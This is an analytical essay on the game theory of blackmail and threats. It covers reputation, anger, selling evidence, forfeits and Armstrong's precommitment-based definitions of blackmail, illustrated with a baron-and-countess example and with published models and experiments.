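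Nothing in this equilibrium binds the baron. After each refusal he drops a hint because he expects to be better off for it, given what the countess will do next. Even a baron who follows causal decision theory would do the same. He briefly loses control of the outcome, since he can't take back a hint, but this happens after she refuses, not before she chooses. A definition of blackmail that required a precommitment would therefore exclude him, although he is extracting money with a threat he would hate to see fulfilled. Armstrong had warned Yudkowsky that other options could play the same role as a precommitment, and a well-placed gossip is one of them.

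### The Chevalier d'Eon

Schwarz and Sonin illustrate the idea with Eon de Beaumont, known as the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who blackmailed Louis XV. After d'Eon fell out with the French ambassador, his superiors told him to resign from the embassy and go home. He had copies of letters so secret that the ambassador didn't know they existed, some of them about the king's preparations to invade Britain. He threatened to show them to the English unless the king gave him money and let him stay.

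The threat looked empty, because publishing the letters could have made d'Eon the most despised traitor on both sides of the Channel. The French court thought his demands ridiculous. He then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the correspondence and vague hints about the rest. France gave him an allowance and let him stay in England.

The pamphlet harmed the king a little and risked much worse harm, since the English might have guessed that d'Eon was keeping secret papers outside the embassy and tried to steal them. The story illustrates why small leaks can be more persuasive than a threat to publish everything, but it doesn't establish that d'Eon and the king reasoned as the model describes. The king may have learned from the pamphlet that d'Eon was more reckless than he had thought, and Ellsberg's account of the blackmailer who appears irrational would explain the king's surrender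 just as well.

### What can break the equilibrium

The threatener must never run out of harm to threaten. Schwarz and Sonin note that if he can inflict harm only a fixed number of times, the victim pays nothing. Suppose d'Eon has ten letters and publishing each one hurts him slightly. When only one is left, publishing it would hurt him and leave him with nothing to threaten, so he won't do it, and the king won't pay to prevent it. Publishing the ninth letter would then bring him no further payments either, so he won't publish that one. The same reasoning applies to each earlier letter, back to the first.

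This is a problem for Schelling's advice to divide a threat into steps, because most punishments, such as cutting an aid budget, come in a limited number of steps. In practice, such a threat may work, but only because the victim doesn't know how many steps remain or doesn't reason that far ahead. A threat of risk doesn't have this weakness. If a warning shot does no damage, the threatener can fire another just like it, and there need never be a last one. The threat would still fail if there were a known final date, because he would have no later payments to protect.

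The equilibrium also requires each side to see what the other has done. The countess must know that the baron has dropped a hint to the gossip, and that the hint carried a real risk of scandal. Otherwise, when no scandal follows, she can't tell whether he took the risk or only pretended to, and he would rather pretend. Schwarz and Sonin describe full observability as an important assumption, and in their model the aggressor can't secretly reduce the risk.

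The threatener may also not know whether a victim who pays too little is defying him or can't afford more. Yared (2010), in *A dynamic theory of war and peace*, studies an aggressive country that demands concessions from a neighbour without knowing what they will cost it. Neither country can fully commit itself. Yared finds that temporary wars can break out in equilibrium, and that war is necessary to sustain peace. The neighbour would always plead poverty if the aggressor always accepted that excuse, so a threatener in this position may have to carry out his threat.

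Even if everything is visible and the game has no end, the countess may never pay. If she expects the baron not to drop hints, she has no reason to pay, and if he expects her never to pay, he has no reason to drop them. This is also an equilibrium, and the paying equilibrium depends on it, because the baron punishes a refusal only to avoid ending up in the one where she never pays. Schwarz and Sonin have shown only that it is possible for him to collect payments without a commitment.

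They also describe equilibria in which the threatener takes risks even though the victim has done nothing unexpected. He might fire a warning shot every five years because the victim would stop paying if he didn't. Or the victim might stop paying for one month a year and resume after a shot at the end of that month. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that the Irish Republican Army's campaign fits this pattern, with occasional attacks that killed relatively few people but could have killed many more, and slow concessions by the British government. But the model has so many equilibria that it could match almost any history of attacks and concessions, which makes the fit weak evidence for it.

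Their claim about nuclear weapons is also doubtful. They argue that a nuclear arsenal brings little bargaining power because it is an "indivisible" threat, whereas a large conventional air force can do its damage bit by bit. This would help explain why, as Henry Kissinger complained in 1957, the United States had gained so little politically from its nuclear monopoly. But their own result implies that a state can divide even an indivisible disaster by creating a small risk of it, as Schelling thought nuclear powers did whenever they fought a limited war. The state's bargaining power then depends on whether it can take some visible action that carries a small risk of nuclear war, and it may have several such actions available.

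The paying equilibrium's strongest assumption is that the baron believes, however many times the countess has refused, that one more hint will make her pay. If she refuses fifty times and he answers each refusal with a 1 per cent hint, the scandal has a 39 per cent chance of breaking. A baron who learned from experience would have decided long before then that she wasn't going to pay, and stopped. If she can convince him of this after two or three refusals, she has run a 2 or 3 per cent risk of scandal, an average loss of 2 or 3, to escape payments that could have cost her up to 9.2. But he also has reason to persist for a while, in the hope of convincing her that he won't stop.

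## Reputation, anger, forfeits and third parties as substitutes for commitment

A baron with a well-placed gossip can collect money from a countess without binding himself, but only if he can keep frightening her month after month. Other things can also substitute for commitment, but each must make revealing the affair better for the baron than silence after the countess refuses, and silence better after she pays.

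### Making an example of the first victim

Suppose the baron knows secrets about many countesses and approaches them one at a time. Each game is like the original, except that a scandal now costs him only 5. If the first countess refuses and he exposes her, he loses 5, but the others may then believe his threats and pay 10 each.

If everyone knows his payoffs and the number of countesses, this fails for the same reason as a threat to publish ten letters one by one. After the last countess he has nobody left to impress, so she can safely refuse. The same is then true of the countess before her, and so on back to the first. Selten made this argument in 1978 about a chain store that could start a costly price war against each new competitor. He called it a paradox because one would expect the store to fight the early competitors.

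Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced the paradox to the competitors' certainty about the store's payoffs. The store can't acquire a reputation because no number of past price wars could change the competitors' forecast that it will tolerate the next newcomer.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt is enough to change this. In their model, there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. Suppose the countesses likewise think there is one chance in 500 that the baron is vindictive, so that he would rather expose a woman who refuses than stay silent. If an ordinary baron lets a refusal pass, he proves that he isn't vindictive. Selten's argument then applies, and nobody pays him again. If he exposes her, the others still can't rule out that he is vindictive. With many countesses to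 come, their doubt is worth far more to him than 5, so he exposes anyone who refuses, just as a vindictive baron would. Each countess can work this out, so she pays.

Towards the end of the line, an ordinary baron has less reason to protect his reputation. The last countess pays only if she thinks the chance of exposure is at least 10 per cent, and by then only a vindictive baron would expose her. With these numbers, every countess except the last two pays in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium.

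Bayes' rule explains why such a small suspicion that the baron is vindictive has such a large effect. A countess refuses to pay only if she thinks the chance of exposure is 10 per cent or less. A vindictive baron would certainly expose her, so if she is exposed, the other countesses become at least ten times as suspicious that he is vindictive. Two punished refusals would raise their suspicion from 0.2 per cent to at least 20 per cent, which is more than enough to make the next countess pay.

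If each scandal costs the baron the original 100, he needs a longer line of victims. Kreps and Wilson find the same basic pattern when a punishment costs more than one victim's compliance is worth, provided enough victims remain.

### How much the argument depends on the doubt

The countesses don't even have to doubt the baron's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that a reputation can survive when every victim knows the threatener's payoffs are ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. Selten's argument needs the payoffs to be common knowledge, which a blackmailer's rarely are. Everyone must know them, know that everyone else knows them, and so on.

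In Milgrom and Roberts's model, competitors have a different doubt. The firm definitely loses by fighting, but its competitors think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always giving way. As this chance shrinks towards zero, a fight becomes less likely, but the threat of one still deters. A reputation may therefore work best where there is least evidence of it. They mention price wars in ocean shipping and coffee as consistent with their theory, but concede that it is hard to tell whether the shipping firms cut prices to deter later rivals.

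The result depends heavily on which small uncertainty the theorist assumes. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a clever choice could produce almost any result, and they saw no basis in game theory for making that choice. The baron profits because the countesses think he might be vindictive. If they had instead wondered whether he was secretly kind, they would have learned something different when he exposed the first countess.

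Patience may not be enough either. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies a setting in which even a very patient player can't be sure that acting tough today will often bring compliance later. There, reputation guarantees him what a commitment would have earned, but only if he values the future enough for some equilibrium to sustain the tough behaviour and the people he faces form their beliefs in a suitably restricted way.

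Blackmailers also find it harder than chain stores to build a reputation, because blackmail is usually secret, while a price war is public. When the baron publishes a countess's letters, his other victims learn of the scandal, but they may not learn that she had refused to pay. If they suspect that he publishes whether or not he is paid, the scandal weakens his assurance that he will stay silent if paid as much as it strengthens his threat.

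Victims can build reputations too. Kreps and Wilson also consider a store that repeatedly faces the same competitor, who may be the kind that enters the market even if a fight is certain. Each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first, and both may take losses for some time. A victim who faces the threat only once has much less reason to fight for a reputation. The baron is therefore better off with many victims who each meet him once than with a single opponent who expects to meet him again.

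### Two victims and a corrupt judge

Kreps and Wilson's store can't adjust what it demands, but a blackmailer can ask for less. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) shows that this flexibility lets him profit from a reputation with as few as two victims, however small their doubt that he is bluffing.

Suppose the baron has two victims who would each lose 100 if exposed, and that exposing either would cost him 50. Each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is vindictive. If he had to demand 10, both would refuse. But the second victim will pay 1 to escape a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, and the first will pay 2.

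The first victim pays more because an ordinary baron now has some reason to expose her. If she refuses and he exposes her, the second victim's suspicion rises to 50 per cent, and the second victim will pay 50. That exactly covers his loss, so he is indifferent between exposing the first victim and letting her off. In equilibrium he exposes her about 1 per cent of the time, and the chance that he is vindictive brings her total risk to 2 per cent. He collects only 3 in all, but he does so without committing himself to anything. If the victims had been certain that he was not vindictive, he would have collected nothing.

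Dal Bó and colleagues apply the model to Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, who extorted bribes from defendants. The legal scholar Ian Ayres argued that defendants who hadn't paid Maloney deserved new trials, partly because sentencing them harshly would have helped him extract money from others. Judge Richard Posner replied that having such an incentive didn't show that Maloney had acted on it. Dal Bó and colleagues think their model settles the dispute in Ayres's favour, since even a judge with a short career ahead of him and little reputation for toughness would gain by punishing those who refuse.

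That goes too far. The model shows that such punishment can be rational, so the threat need not be empty, but Posner's objection was about what Maloney did. Also, the judge in the model punishes people who have turned down a demand, whereas Ayres was concerned with defendants who had never discussed a bribe. Sentencing those defendants harshly teaches later ones to pay only if the later ones believe that paying would have helped.

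### A baron who will want revenge

A vindictive baron's threat can be credible even if he will have no later victims. Game theorists usually treat a taste for revenge as a fixed part of someone's payoffs, but anger tends to come from disappointment, so it depends on what the person expected. Psychological game theory allows for this by letting payoffs depend on beliefs. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, use it to explain how making a threat could by itself make the threat credible.

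In their model, a player's frustration is the gap between what he expected to get and the most he can still get. He then maximises

own payoff − *θ* × frustration × the other player's payoff,

where *θ* measures how strongly frustration makes him want to hurt the other person. Suppose the baron expected the countess to pay 10 and she refuses. The most he can now get is 0, so his frustration is 10. Silence is worth 0 to him. Revealing is worth −100 + *θ* × 10 × 100, which is positive if *θ* is above 0.1. A baron with that much temper will reveal the affair, and a countess who knows this will pay. Once she has paid, he has what he expected and isn't frustrated, so he keeps quiet. Anger therefore provides the assurance along with the threat.

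If the same baron had expected her to refuse, his frustration would be 0 and he would stay silent however bad his temper. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both expect payment and she pays, and one in which both expect refusal and she refuses. A threat can move them from the second to the first. If he says he will reveal the affair and sees that she believes him, he will expect to be paid and will be furious if he isn't. Strangely, the model implies that a baron who demands 50 and confidently expects to get it needs only a fifth of the temper to carry out his threat, because a refusal would frustrate him five times as much.

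Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the theory on 294 people, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. In one version, the first player could share, which gave her $7 and the second player $13. If she grabbed instead, the second player could accept $3 and leave her with $17, or punish her, which left both with nothing. In half the sessions, the second player could send a message. First players shared 58 per cent of the time when messages were possible and 41 per cent when they weren't.

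About half of the messages contained threats. In the simpler of the two games, second players punished 43 per cent of grabs after threatening to, but only 18 per cent after sending some other message. A 43 per cent chance of exposure would persuade the countess, who needs only 10 per cent.

Whether the threats caused the punishment is less clear. The overall rate of punishment was 30 per cent with and without messages. Perhaps the people who sent threats were going to punish anyway. In a survey, those who sent more threats described themselves as readier to punish unfairness. Dufwenberg and colleagues answer that comparing the overall rates is misleading, because second players could punish only when someone had grabbed. They also asked players for their plans before the choices, and found that second players planned to punish more often when messages were possible. The link between threats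 and punishment also held when they compared each person's own rounds. But someone may threaten in exactly the rounds when he already means to punish.

The cost of punishing mattered even more. Without messages, second players in the simpler game punished 65 per cent of grabs when it cost them $1, but only 8 per cent when it cost them $5. Even at $5, punishing cost them a third of what it cost the other player. The baron would lose as much as the countess, and few people may be angry enough to punish on those terms.

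Anger also fades. *Threats and Anger* (Battigalli, 2025), a set of lecture slides on the underlying theory, cites an experiment in which people who had to wait before they could retaliate became less aggressive. A baron who needs a week to get his letters printed is therefore less frightening than one who can reveal their contents immediately. In one version of the theory, people get angry only at those who meant to frustrate them, so a baron who thinks the countess refused by mistake wouldn't punish her. Battigalli describes the evidence as mixed. One experiment found that the simplest model explained the behaviour of unlucky losers poorly, and another found that the theory fitted men better than women.

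An angry person also needs the means to take revenge. In *Hold-Up*, Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen study investors whose partners may try to take an unfair share of the proceeds. They find that the threat of revenge protects investors only if the investors control the proceeds. Similarly, a baron who has handed over all the letters can't use them for revenge, however angry he is.

Reputation and anger also support each other. An even-tempered baron can build a reputation only if his victims think he might be vindictive, and they have reason to think so because some people are vindictive.

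### Selling the evidence

A blackmailer who would suffer from a scandal can pass the threat to someone who would gain from it. One of Armstrong's readers found an example in the third season of the television series *24*. The president's former wife has helped cause a man's death, and the president has helped her cover it up. She can't credibly threaten to expose him, because she would be in far worse trouble than him. Instead she sells evidence to his election opponent, who tells the president to withdraw or see it published.

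The ideal buyer gains from publication only if the victim has refused. The opponent is such a buyer because he has reason to publish only while the president stays in the race. A newspaper would be a poor buyer because it profits from the story whether or not the victim has given way.

Suppose a rival wants the countess's post at court, which is worth 30 to him. Publishing the baron's letters would force her out, but he would lose 5 by doing it. If she refuses to resign, he gains 25 by publishing. If she resigns, he already has the post, and publishing would only lose him 5. She therefore believes both his threat and his assurance, and she resigns if losing the post would hurt her less than the scandal.

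The sale avoids both obstacles that Shavell and Spier found in games with a known end. It transfers the threat from the baron, who would lose by carrying it out, to the rival, who would gain. The rival has nothing more to gain by acting once she has resigned.

The baron still bears the risk that the countess won't resign. If he sells the letters for 20 and she refuses, the scandal costs him 100, so he should sell only if he thinks the chance of her refusing is below one in five. Another of Armstrong's readers pointed out that a president known to refuse all such demands would be safe for this reason. The opponent would still be glad to buy the evidence and publish it, but the former wife would foresee prison and refuse to sell. The same reader added that a president betrayed in this way might well want revenge, so anger can also protect a victim by making the sale riskier.

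The baron could keep the profit for himself by hiring an agent instead of finding a buyer, but an agent has no interest of his own in publishing, so the baron must rely on the agent's obedience. In a comic story by Armstrong, the baron's acolyte has orders to publish the letters unless the countess hands over a vase. A servant breaks the vase, and the acolyte publishes the letters anyway. An agent allowed to use his own judgment would have spared everyone the scandal, but the countess could also have simply refused the demand and then talked him out of publishing.

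Victims also judge a threat by who delivers it. *Paying for Power* reports a field experiment with consumers who were behind on their bills. Those whom a linesman had originally visited did not respond to later threats, while those who had never dealt with one reduced their arrears. The gap narrowed when the experimenters required the linesmen to follow up on threats. A baron who sends a lenient agent may do worse than one who writes to the countess himself.

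### A deposit of 120

The baron can also change his own payoffs with a forfeit. He deposits 120 with a banker before approaching the countess, then shows her the contract. If she refuses and he stays silent, the banker keeps the money. Otherwise the baron gets it back.

| | Baron stays silent | Baron reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Countess pays** | (10, −10) | (−90, −110) |
| **Countess refuses** | (−120, 0) | (−100, −100) |

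Only one number has changed from the original game. After a refusal, revealing now costs the baron 100 and silence costs him 120, so he reveals. After a payment, he still prefers silence. The countess loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses, so she pays, and he recovers his deposit. Any forfeit above 100 would work, and it costs him nothing if she never refuses by mistake.

The baron's target has to know about the deposit. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li 2026) studies a model of contracts in which one party may be tempted to break her promise and only she knows how strongly. Under a standard restriction on what others may infer from unexpected offers, she earns no more than if everyone knew her to be the least trustworthy kind. The model is about promises, but a secret deposit wouldn't help the baron's threat either.

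The contract is weak because the banker has reason to renegotiate it. If the countess refuses to pay and the baron reveals the affair, he loses 100 and the banker gets nothing. The banker could offer to keep only 50 of the deposit and return the other 70 if the baron stays silent. The baron would then lose 50 instead of 100, the banker would gain 50, and the countess would escape the scandal. All three would prefer this to the original contract, and a countess who foresees this will refuse to pay. The buyer's bet in Schelling's house example had the same flaw.

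The baron therefore needs a banker who won't bargain. He might choose one who holds many such deposits and would lose customers if he were known to release people from them. The forfeit would then still depend on a reputation, but the banker's rather than the baron's.

A forfeit that is too small to work alone may still help. The baron would rather lose a deposit of 60 than reveal the affair. But Kreps and Wilson note that a store with a reputation to protect doesn't have to make fighting profitable. It may be enough to make fighting possible and to raise its competitors' estimate of the chance that it would fight. A deposit could do this for the baron if vindictive people were more willing than others to make one.

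### Whether these are commitments under another name

The forfeit is a precommitment in the ordinary sense, but we can describe the episode without that word. The baron first chooses whether to make a deposit. The countess sees what he has done and pays or refuses, and he then reveals the affair or stays silent. Each is free to choose any available move on each turn, and backward induction gives the result. An irrevocable order to an agent is also an ordinary move, after which the baron has no more moves.

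We can write any commitment device into a larger game in this way, so Yudkowsky's "land of no precommitments" is not well defined until someone lists the moves available there. Excluding every move that changes later payoffs would rule out too much. For example, it would rule out the baron moving abroad for the weather, because a scandal at home might then hardly hurt him. But if we allow such moves, we need a reason to exclude deposits.

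One possible reason is that a deposit needs someone to enforce it. After the countess refuses, the banker has to hold the baron to a contract that neither man still wants. A baron who is angry, or who is thinking of his next ten victims, needs no enforcement because by then he wants to expose her. Dal Bó and colleagues make a similar distinction. They contrast their model with an earlier one by Konrad and Skaperdas, in which an extorter makes his threat credible by sinking costs in advance, and say they took the harder approach of ruling out such moves.

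Enforcement alone doesn't distinguish all the cases, however. A driver who can no longer stop has committed himself without anyone's help, as has a baron who has sold his letters and can't get them back. It is more useful to ask what each option still requires.

| Option | What the baron does before she chooses | Whom he depends on | What has to be true of him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Nothing to do with her | Later victims who learn what he did | They can't rule out that he is vindictive |
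| Anger | At most, utters the threat | Nobody | He would want revenge enough to pay for it |
| Sale | Hands over the evidence | A buyer who gains only if she refuses | Nothing |
| Agent | Gives orders he can't withdraw | An agent who obeys them | Nothing |
| Forfeit | Deposits the money | A holder who won't release him | Nothing |

The last three would work for a baron who never gets angry and has only one victim, but he has to act in advance and give something up. Relying on reputation or anger leaves him all his options, but reputation requires future dealings and anger requires a certain temperament, and not every blackmailer has these.

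Anger is the hardest to classify. If the baron would be furious at any refusal, his statement that he will reveal the affair is a warning in Schelling's sense, because he is truthfully reporting what he will want to do. But in Dufwenberg and colleagues' model, he may be furious only because he expected to be paid, and he may have expected that only because he made the threat. In that case, his threat has changed the payoffs of his later choice, as the deposit did, and they write that threats can "generate credible commitments". An angry baron can blackmail the countess without precommitment if the word covers only arrangements that someone else enforces, but if saying "pay me or I'll tell" can count, it covers almost anything that makes a threat credible.

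## Definitions of blackmail that assume a precommitment

Because the word "precommitment" can cover so much or so little, a definition of blackmail that requires one needs careful testing. Armstrong put the requirement first in his 2013 post, where he asked whether the following is blackmail:

1. I precommit to do X unless you do Y (the binding condition).
2. I would not do X if I knew you would never do Y (the cost condition).
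3. You would rather I had not made the precommitment (the harm condition).

The names in brackets are added here. Armstrong never claimed that the formula worked, and he immediately gave an apparent counterexample.

### The letters and the MacGuffin

Armstrong's first case, which he called textbook blackmail, is a pair of lovers, a baron and a countess. The baron has letters that would hurt them both if published. X is publishing the letters and Y is the countess paying him money. With the baron's payoffs, all three conditions hold. He has bound himself to publish unless she pays. If he knew she would never pay, he would stay silent and get 0 rather than publish and get −100. She would rather he had not bound himself, because then she would have 0 instead of −10.

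In the second case, someone owns a MacGuffin, an object that another person wants. The owner values it at £9 and precommits to reject any offer of £10 or less. If he knew that the buyer would never go above £10, he would take £9.50, so rejecting that offer is against his interest. The buyer would prefer that he hadn't precommitted, because she might have bought it for £9.50. This case also meets the conditions, but it looks like ordinary haggling.

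Armstrong originally noted in the post that the case would change if the owner valued the MacGuffin at £11, but he removed the note after a commenter called wedrifid quoted it. An owner with that valuation would reject £10 whatever he expected the buyer to do, so the cost condition would fail. The buyer may be unable to tell the two owners apart, since both say they won't take £10. Under the formula, the original owner is blackmailing her, while the one who values the MacGuffin at £11 is giving what Schelling called a warning.

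Armstrong then supposed that the owner had paid £500 for the MacGuffin and that the buyer values it at £1,000. Holding out for more than £10 now "feels utterly reasonable", he wrote, yet the formal structure is the same. The £500 is already spent, so the owner would still gain by accepting £9.50. In the comments he kept the structure but made a sale look vicious, by having the owner of a bauble that can save a civilisation precommit to reject anything less than 99.9 per cent of what the civilisation is worth.

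Another commenter, Emile, suggested that publishing letters feels more like an action than rejecting an offer does. He added that a blackmailer either commits to publish or doesn't, while a seller can choose from a range of prices, so no single price seems like much of an offence. This may explain why people react differently to the two cases, but the baron can also choose how much to demand, and he is still blackmailing rather than haggling.

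The two cases may be less alike than Armstrong thought. The harm condition depends on what would have happened without the precommitment. If the owner and the buyer would have settled on £500 anyway, his refusal to go as low as £10 does not harm her. The cost condition depends on how we describe Y. The baron would rather stay silent even if the countess would never pay him, but the owner would not give the MacGuffin away. His refusal is against his interest only because Y is "offer more than £10" rather than "offer something".

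A commenter in Armstrong's follow-up thread, *Semi open thread blackmail*, relied on this difference when someone asked about a man who won't hand over a chicken unless he gets $5. The commenter thought it was blackmail only if the man would rather give the chicken away than keep it. By that test, the letters are blackmail and the MacGuffin is trade. The test is a stricter version of the cost condition and doesn't use the binding condition.

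### The winged sandal

Armstrong's comic story, in which the acolyte publishes the letters because of a broken vase, continues with harder cases. In one, the countess has acquired a god's left winged sandal, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The baron, who has no use for either, sets out to buy the right sandal and sell it to her at an inflated price. He wouldn't buy it if he knew she would never buy it from him, and she would rather he stayed out of it and let her buy the sandal herself. His purchase meets the cost and harm conditions but not the binding condition, because he has not committed himself to do anything unless she pays. He also has to pay for the sandal even if she gives in, whereas he would not have to carry out a threat that succeeded.

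The baron then remembers that he has already bought the shop and everything in it, and has ordered the contents donated to charity, so he cancels the donation. Again he would have no reason to do this if she would never buy, and Armstrong assumes she would prefer the donation to go ahead. But the baron has only withdrawn an instruction, which doesn't bind him. When a puppy chews up the sandal, he trades his useless phone to the god Hephaestus for a replacement, which leaves the god too busy for a while to make one for her. This trade also meets the cost and harm conditions but not the binding condition.

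Finally he sets a minimum price. He reckons the new sandal has cost him 19.98 silver pieces, so he publicly resolves to take no less than 20 and orders his acolyte to kill his prize kangaroo if he fails to get it. All three conditions now hold. The threatened loss of the kangaroo binds him to his price. If he knew she would never pay 20, he would want to be free to take 19.99 or any lower price, since the sandal is worth nothing to him. She would also prefer him to be free to take less. On his way to meet her, he realises that his costs were at least 200, counting the nights with her that he has missed. Selling for 20 would now leave him with a large overall loss, but he has already borne those costs, so under the formula he is still blackmailing her.

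He briefly considers cancelling the precommitment and giving her the sandal, then decides against it. Armstrong asks whether this decision is blackmail too. If making the commitment was blackmail, it is hard to see why leaving it in place would be innocent when he could still withdraw it.

| What the baron does | Binding | Cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the letters published unless she pays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
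| Buys the sandal to resell to her | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels the donation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a new sandal made | No | Yes | Yes |
| Commits to a minimum price of 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves that commitment in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The binding condition excludes the baron's attempts to corner the market in right sandals but includes his minimum price, which is the most ordinary thing he does. Many people would instead count the attempts to corner the market as blackmail and not the minimum price. The story's own definition has no binding condition. Under it, the baron commits blackmail if he does something that is bad for him in itself, that makes sense only as a way to force the countess to act, and that she would like to prevent. Armstrong suggests that most of these episodes fit this definition, from the purchase to the minimum price.

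### Wishing one had refused in advance

Oscar Cunningham, a commenter on the 2013 post, proposed a definition based on what the victim would wish she had done. A precommitment is blackmail if it makes her wish she had already committed to refusing the other party's demand in response to that precommitment, and had told him so. The countess's case fits this definition. If the baron had known from the start that she would refuse, his best option would have been to leave her alone, and she would have kept her 10.

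This definition has no separate cost condition, but it often gives the same result. Suppose the baron has the newspaper's offer, which would leave him with 50 after the scandal, and he binds himself to keep quiet if the countess pays him exactly 50. If she had committed herself to refuse, he would have sold the story and she would have lost 100, so she has no reason to regret not committing. But if he demands 60, she can regret not having ruled out paying 60, because he would then have had reason to settle for 50.

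Armstrong replied that "every example I've come up with is covered by that definition", and the newspaper case shows why. The definition covers any precommitment that gets someone more than the least he would have accepted. The owner of the MacGuffin would accept anything above £9. If he commits to a price of £504.50, which would split the £991 gain from the sale equally, the buyer can still wish she had ruled out that price in advance and made him lower it.

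The same reasoning applies to the buyer. If she commits to paying no more than £500, the owner can wish he had ruled that out. So any price between £9 and £1,000 is blackmail if one of them has committed to it first. Two agents who refused everything the definition covers could never trade at such a price, which defeats Armstrong's purpose. Cunningham soon decided that the puzzle was really about how to divide the gains from trade.

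### Extortion as the best available commitment

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, give a mathematical definition of extortion. Players commit in a fixed order, and each can make his action depend on the actions of those who commit after him. An extortion is a set of commitments, one for each player, in which each player's commitment is the best he can make given the earlier commitments and how later players will respond. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* traces the idea of conditional commitments to a 1956 article by Schelling.

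In one of their examples, one player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| **Bottom** | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

The column player does better with left whatever the row player does, so if neither can commit, the row player chooses top and both get 2. Suppose instead that the column player first commits to answering top with right and bottom with left. The row player then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so he chooses bottom and the column player gets 3. This also meets Armstrong's three conditions. The column player has committed to a response that would lower his own payoff by 2, and the row player ends up with 1 instead of 2.

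Harrenstein and colleagues describe, for two-player games, how the player who commits first can find his best commitment. He starts with the outcome he likes most. For each action the other player could take to avoid it, he plans the response that would hurt her most. If she would gain nothing by avoiding the outcome, this plan is his best commitment. Otherwise he tries the outcome he likes next best.

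The baron would start with the outcome in which the countess pays and he stays silent. He would then plan to reveal the affair if she refused. That plan would be enough, because −100 is worse for her than −10. The owner of the MacGuffin would start with a sale at £1,000 and plan to reject every lower offer. That would also be enough, because the buyer gets nothing either way and the definition resolves ties in favour of whoever committed earlier. Harrenstein and colleagues describe a conditional extortion as one promise combined with a number of threats. On this view, a price tag is a promise to sell at one price and a threat to refuse all lower ones.

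An extortion in this sense need not harm anyone. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two countries get 3 each from peace and 1 each from mutual attack, while a country that attacks alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The first country to commit would most like to attack alone, but it can't force this outcome, because the other country can always get at least 1 by attacking. Its next choice is peace, so it commits to hold back if and only if the other does. The other country then gets 3 instead of 1, so Armstrong's harm condition fails, but this is still an extortion. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that every finite game has at least one extortion, whatever the order in which the players commit.

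They also prove that committing first never hurts a player in a two-player game if commitments can be conditional, but it can in a game with three players. In their example, two allies want the same outcome, and a third player can spoil it by choosing right. One ally has no action that would hurt her after she chooses right. If he commits first, she chooses right and gets 2, and the allies get 1 each. If the other ally commits first, he can threaten a response that leaves everyone with 0, so she gives in and accepts 1, and the allies get 2 each.

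Landis and Schwartzbach likewise find that a third party can sometimes cancel a threat by threatening the threatener, but only if he commits early enough. A third party who commits last knows he would certainly have to carry out his threat, so he won't make it. The countess's brother can protect her by vowing to shoot the baron, but not if the baron has already committed to his own threat.

Harrenstein and colleagues do not specify what determines the order in which players commit, and they assume that every commitment is absolutely binding. They accept that this assumption may be implausible in some situations, but prefer to study the ideal case first. They also show that extortions match the backward-induction solutions of a larger game in which the commitments are themselves moves, so they could state their mathematics without the word "commitment".

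### Too broad and too narrow

Definitions like these have two faults. The first is that they count too many things as blackmail. An agent who refused everything that fits Armstrong's formula might turn down a MacGuffin worth £1,000 to her because the owner insisted on a price of £10.01.

The second fault of these definitions is that they leave out threats made credible by other means, such as a bad temper or a well-placed gossip. They also leave out bluffs. If the baron has made no precommitment but the countess believes his threat and pays, most people would say that he has blackmailed her. In *Semi open thread blackmail*, a commenter called Decius argued that the credibility of a precommitment affects how well blackmail works, but not whether it is blackmail.

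In *Is that a threat?*, a paper in the philosophy of language, Schiller also treats the two questions separately. He holds that the point of a threat is to change the conditions under which someone makes a decision, and he discusses commitment as part of what makes a threat appear credible. In one of his examples, friends can't agree on a film and one says, "Well, maybe I'll just go home..." Schiller counts this as a threat even though nobody wants the speaker to go home, including the speaker, who has not bound himself to do so and may well be bluffing.

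The cost condition excludes other cases. A second commenter in the *Semi open thread blackmail* discussion imagined a baron who truthfully tells the countess that a tabloid has offered him $100,000 for her letters, and offers them to her for $50,000. The commenter thought this was blackmail in ordinary usage, although the baron would profit from publication. The cost condition also excludes the threateners in Shavell and Spier's model who collect payments even though they would gain by carrying out their threats.

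The definition excludes some cases of blackmail and includes some cases that aren't blackmail, and correcting one fault tends to make the other worse. If "precommitment" includes reputation, the definition covers the blackmailer who has made an example of earlier victims, but also the shopkeeper who is known never to give discounts. Dropping the binding condition adds the baron who relies on a gossip, but also the baron who buys up sandals.

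The best defence of these definitions is that they describe a source of bargaining power and needn't match how people ordinarily use the word "blackmail". Someone who can fix his response before the other side chooses has the same kind of advantage whether he is selling his silence or a pair of sandals. Harrenstein and colleagues say they are concerned with the tactics of commitment, and they can work out when committing early is an advantage without asking whether anyone would call the result extortion. This is a good defence for a theory of who gets what, but it doesn't help Armstrong, who wanted agents to treat the baron and the seller differently.

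The commenter with the tabloid example gave a more practical defence, arguing that a narrow definition picks out the threats that call for a different response. Suppose a baronet also has letters, but would have to pay to get them published. The countess should commit to refusing the baronet, because he will then have no reason to threaten her. She shouldn't commit to refusing the baron, because he would then sell his letters to the tabloid.

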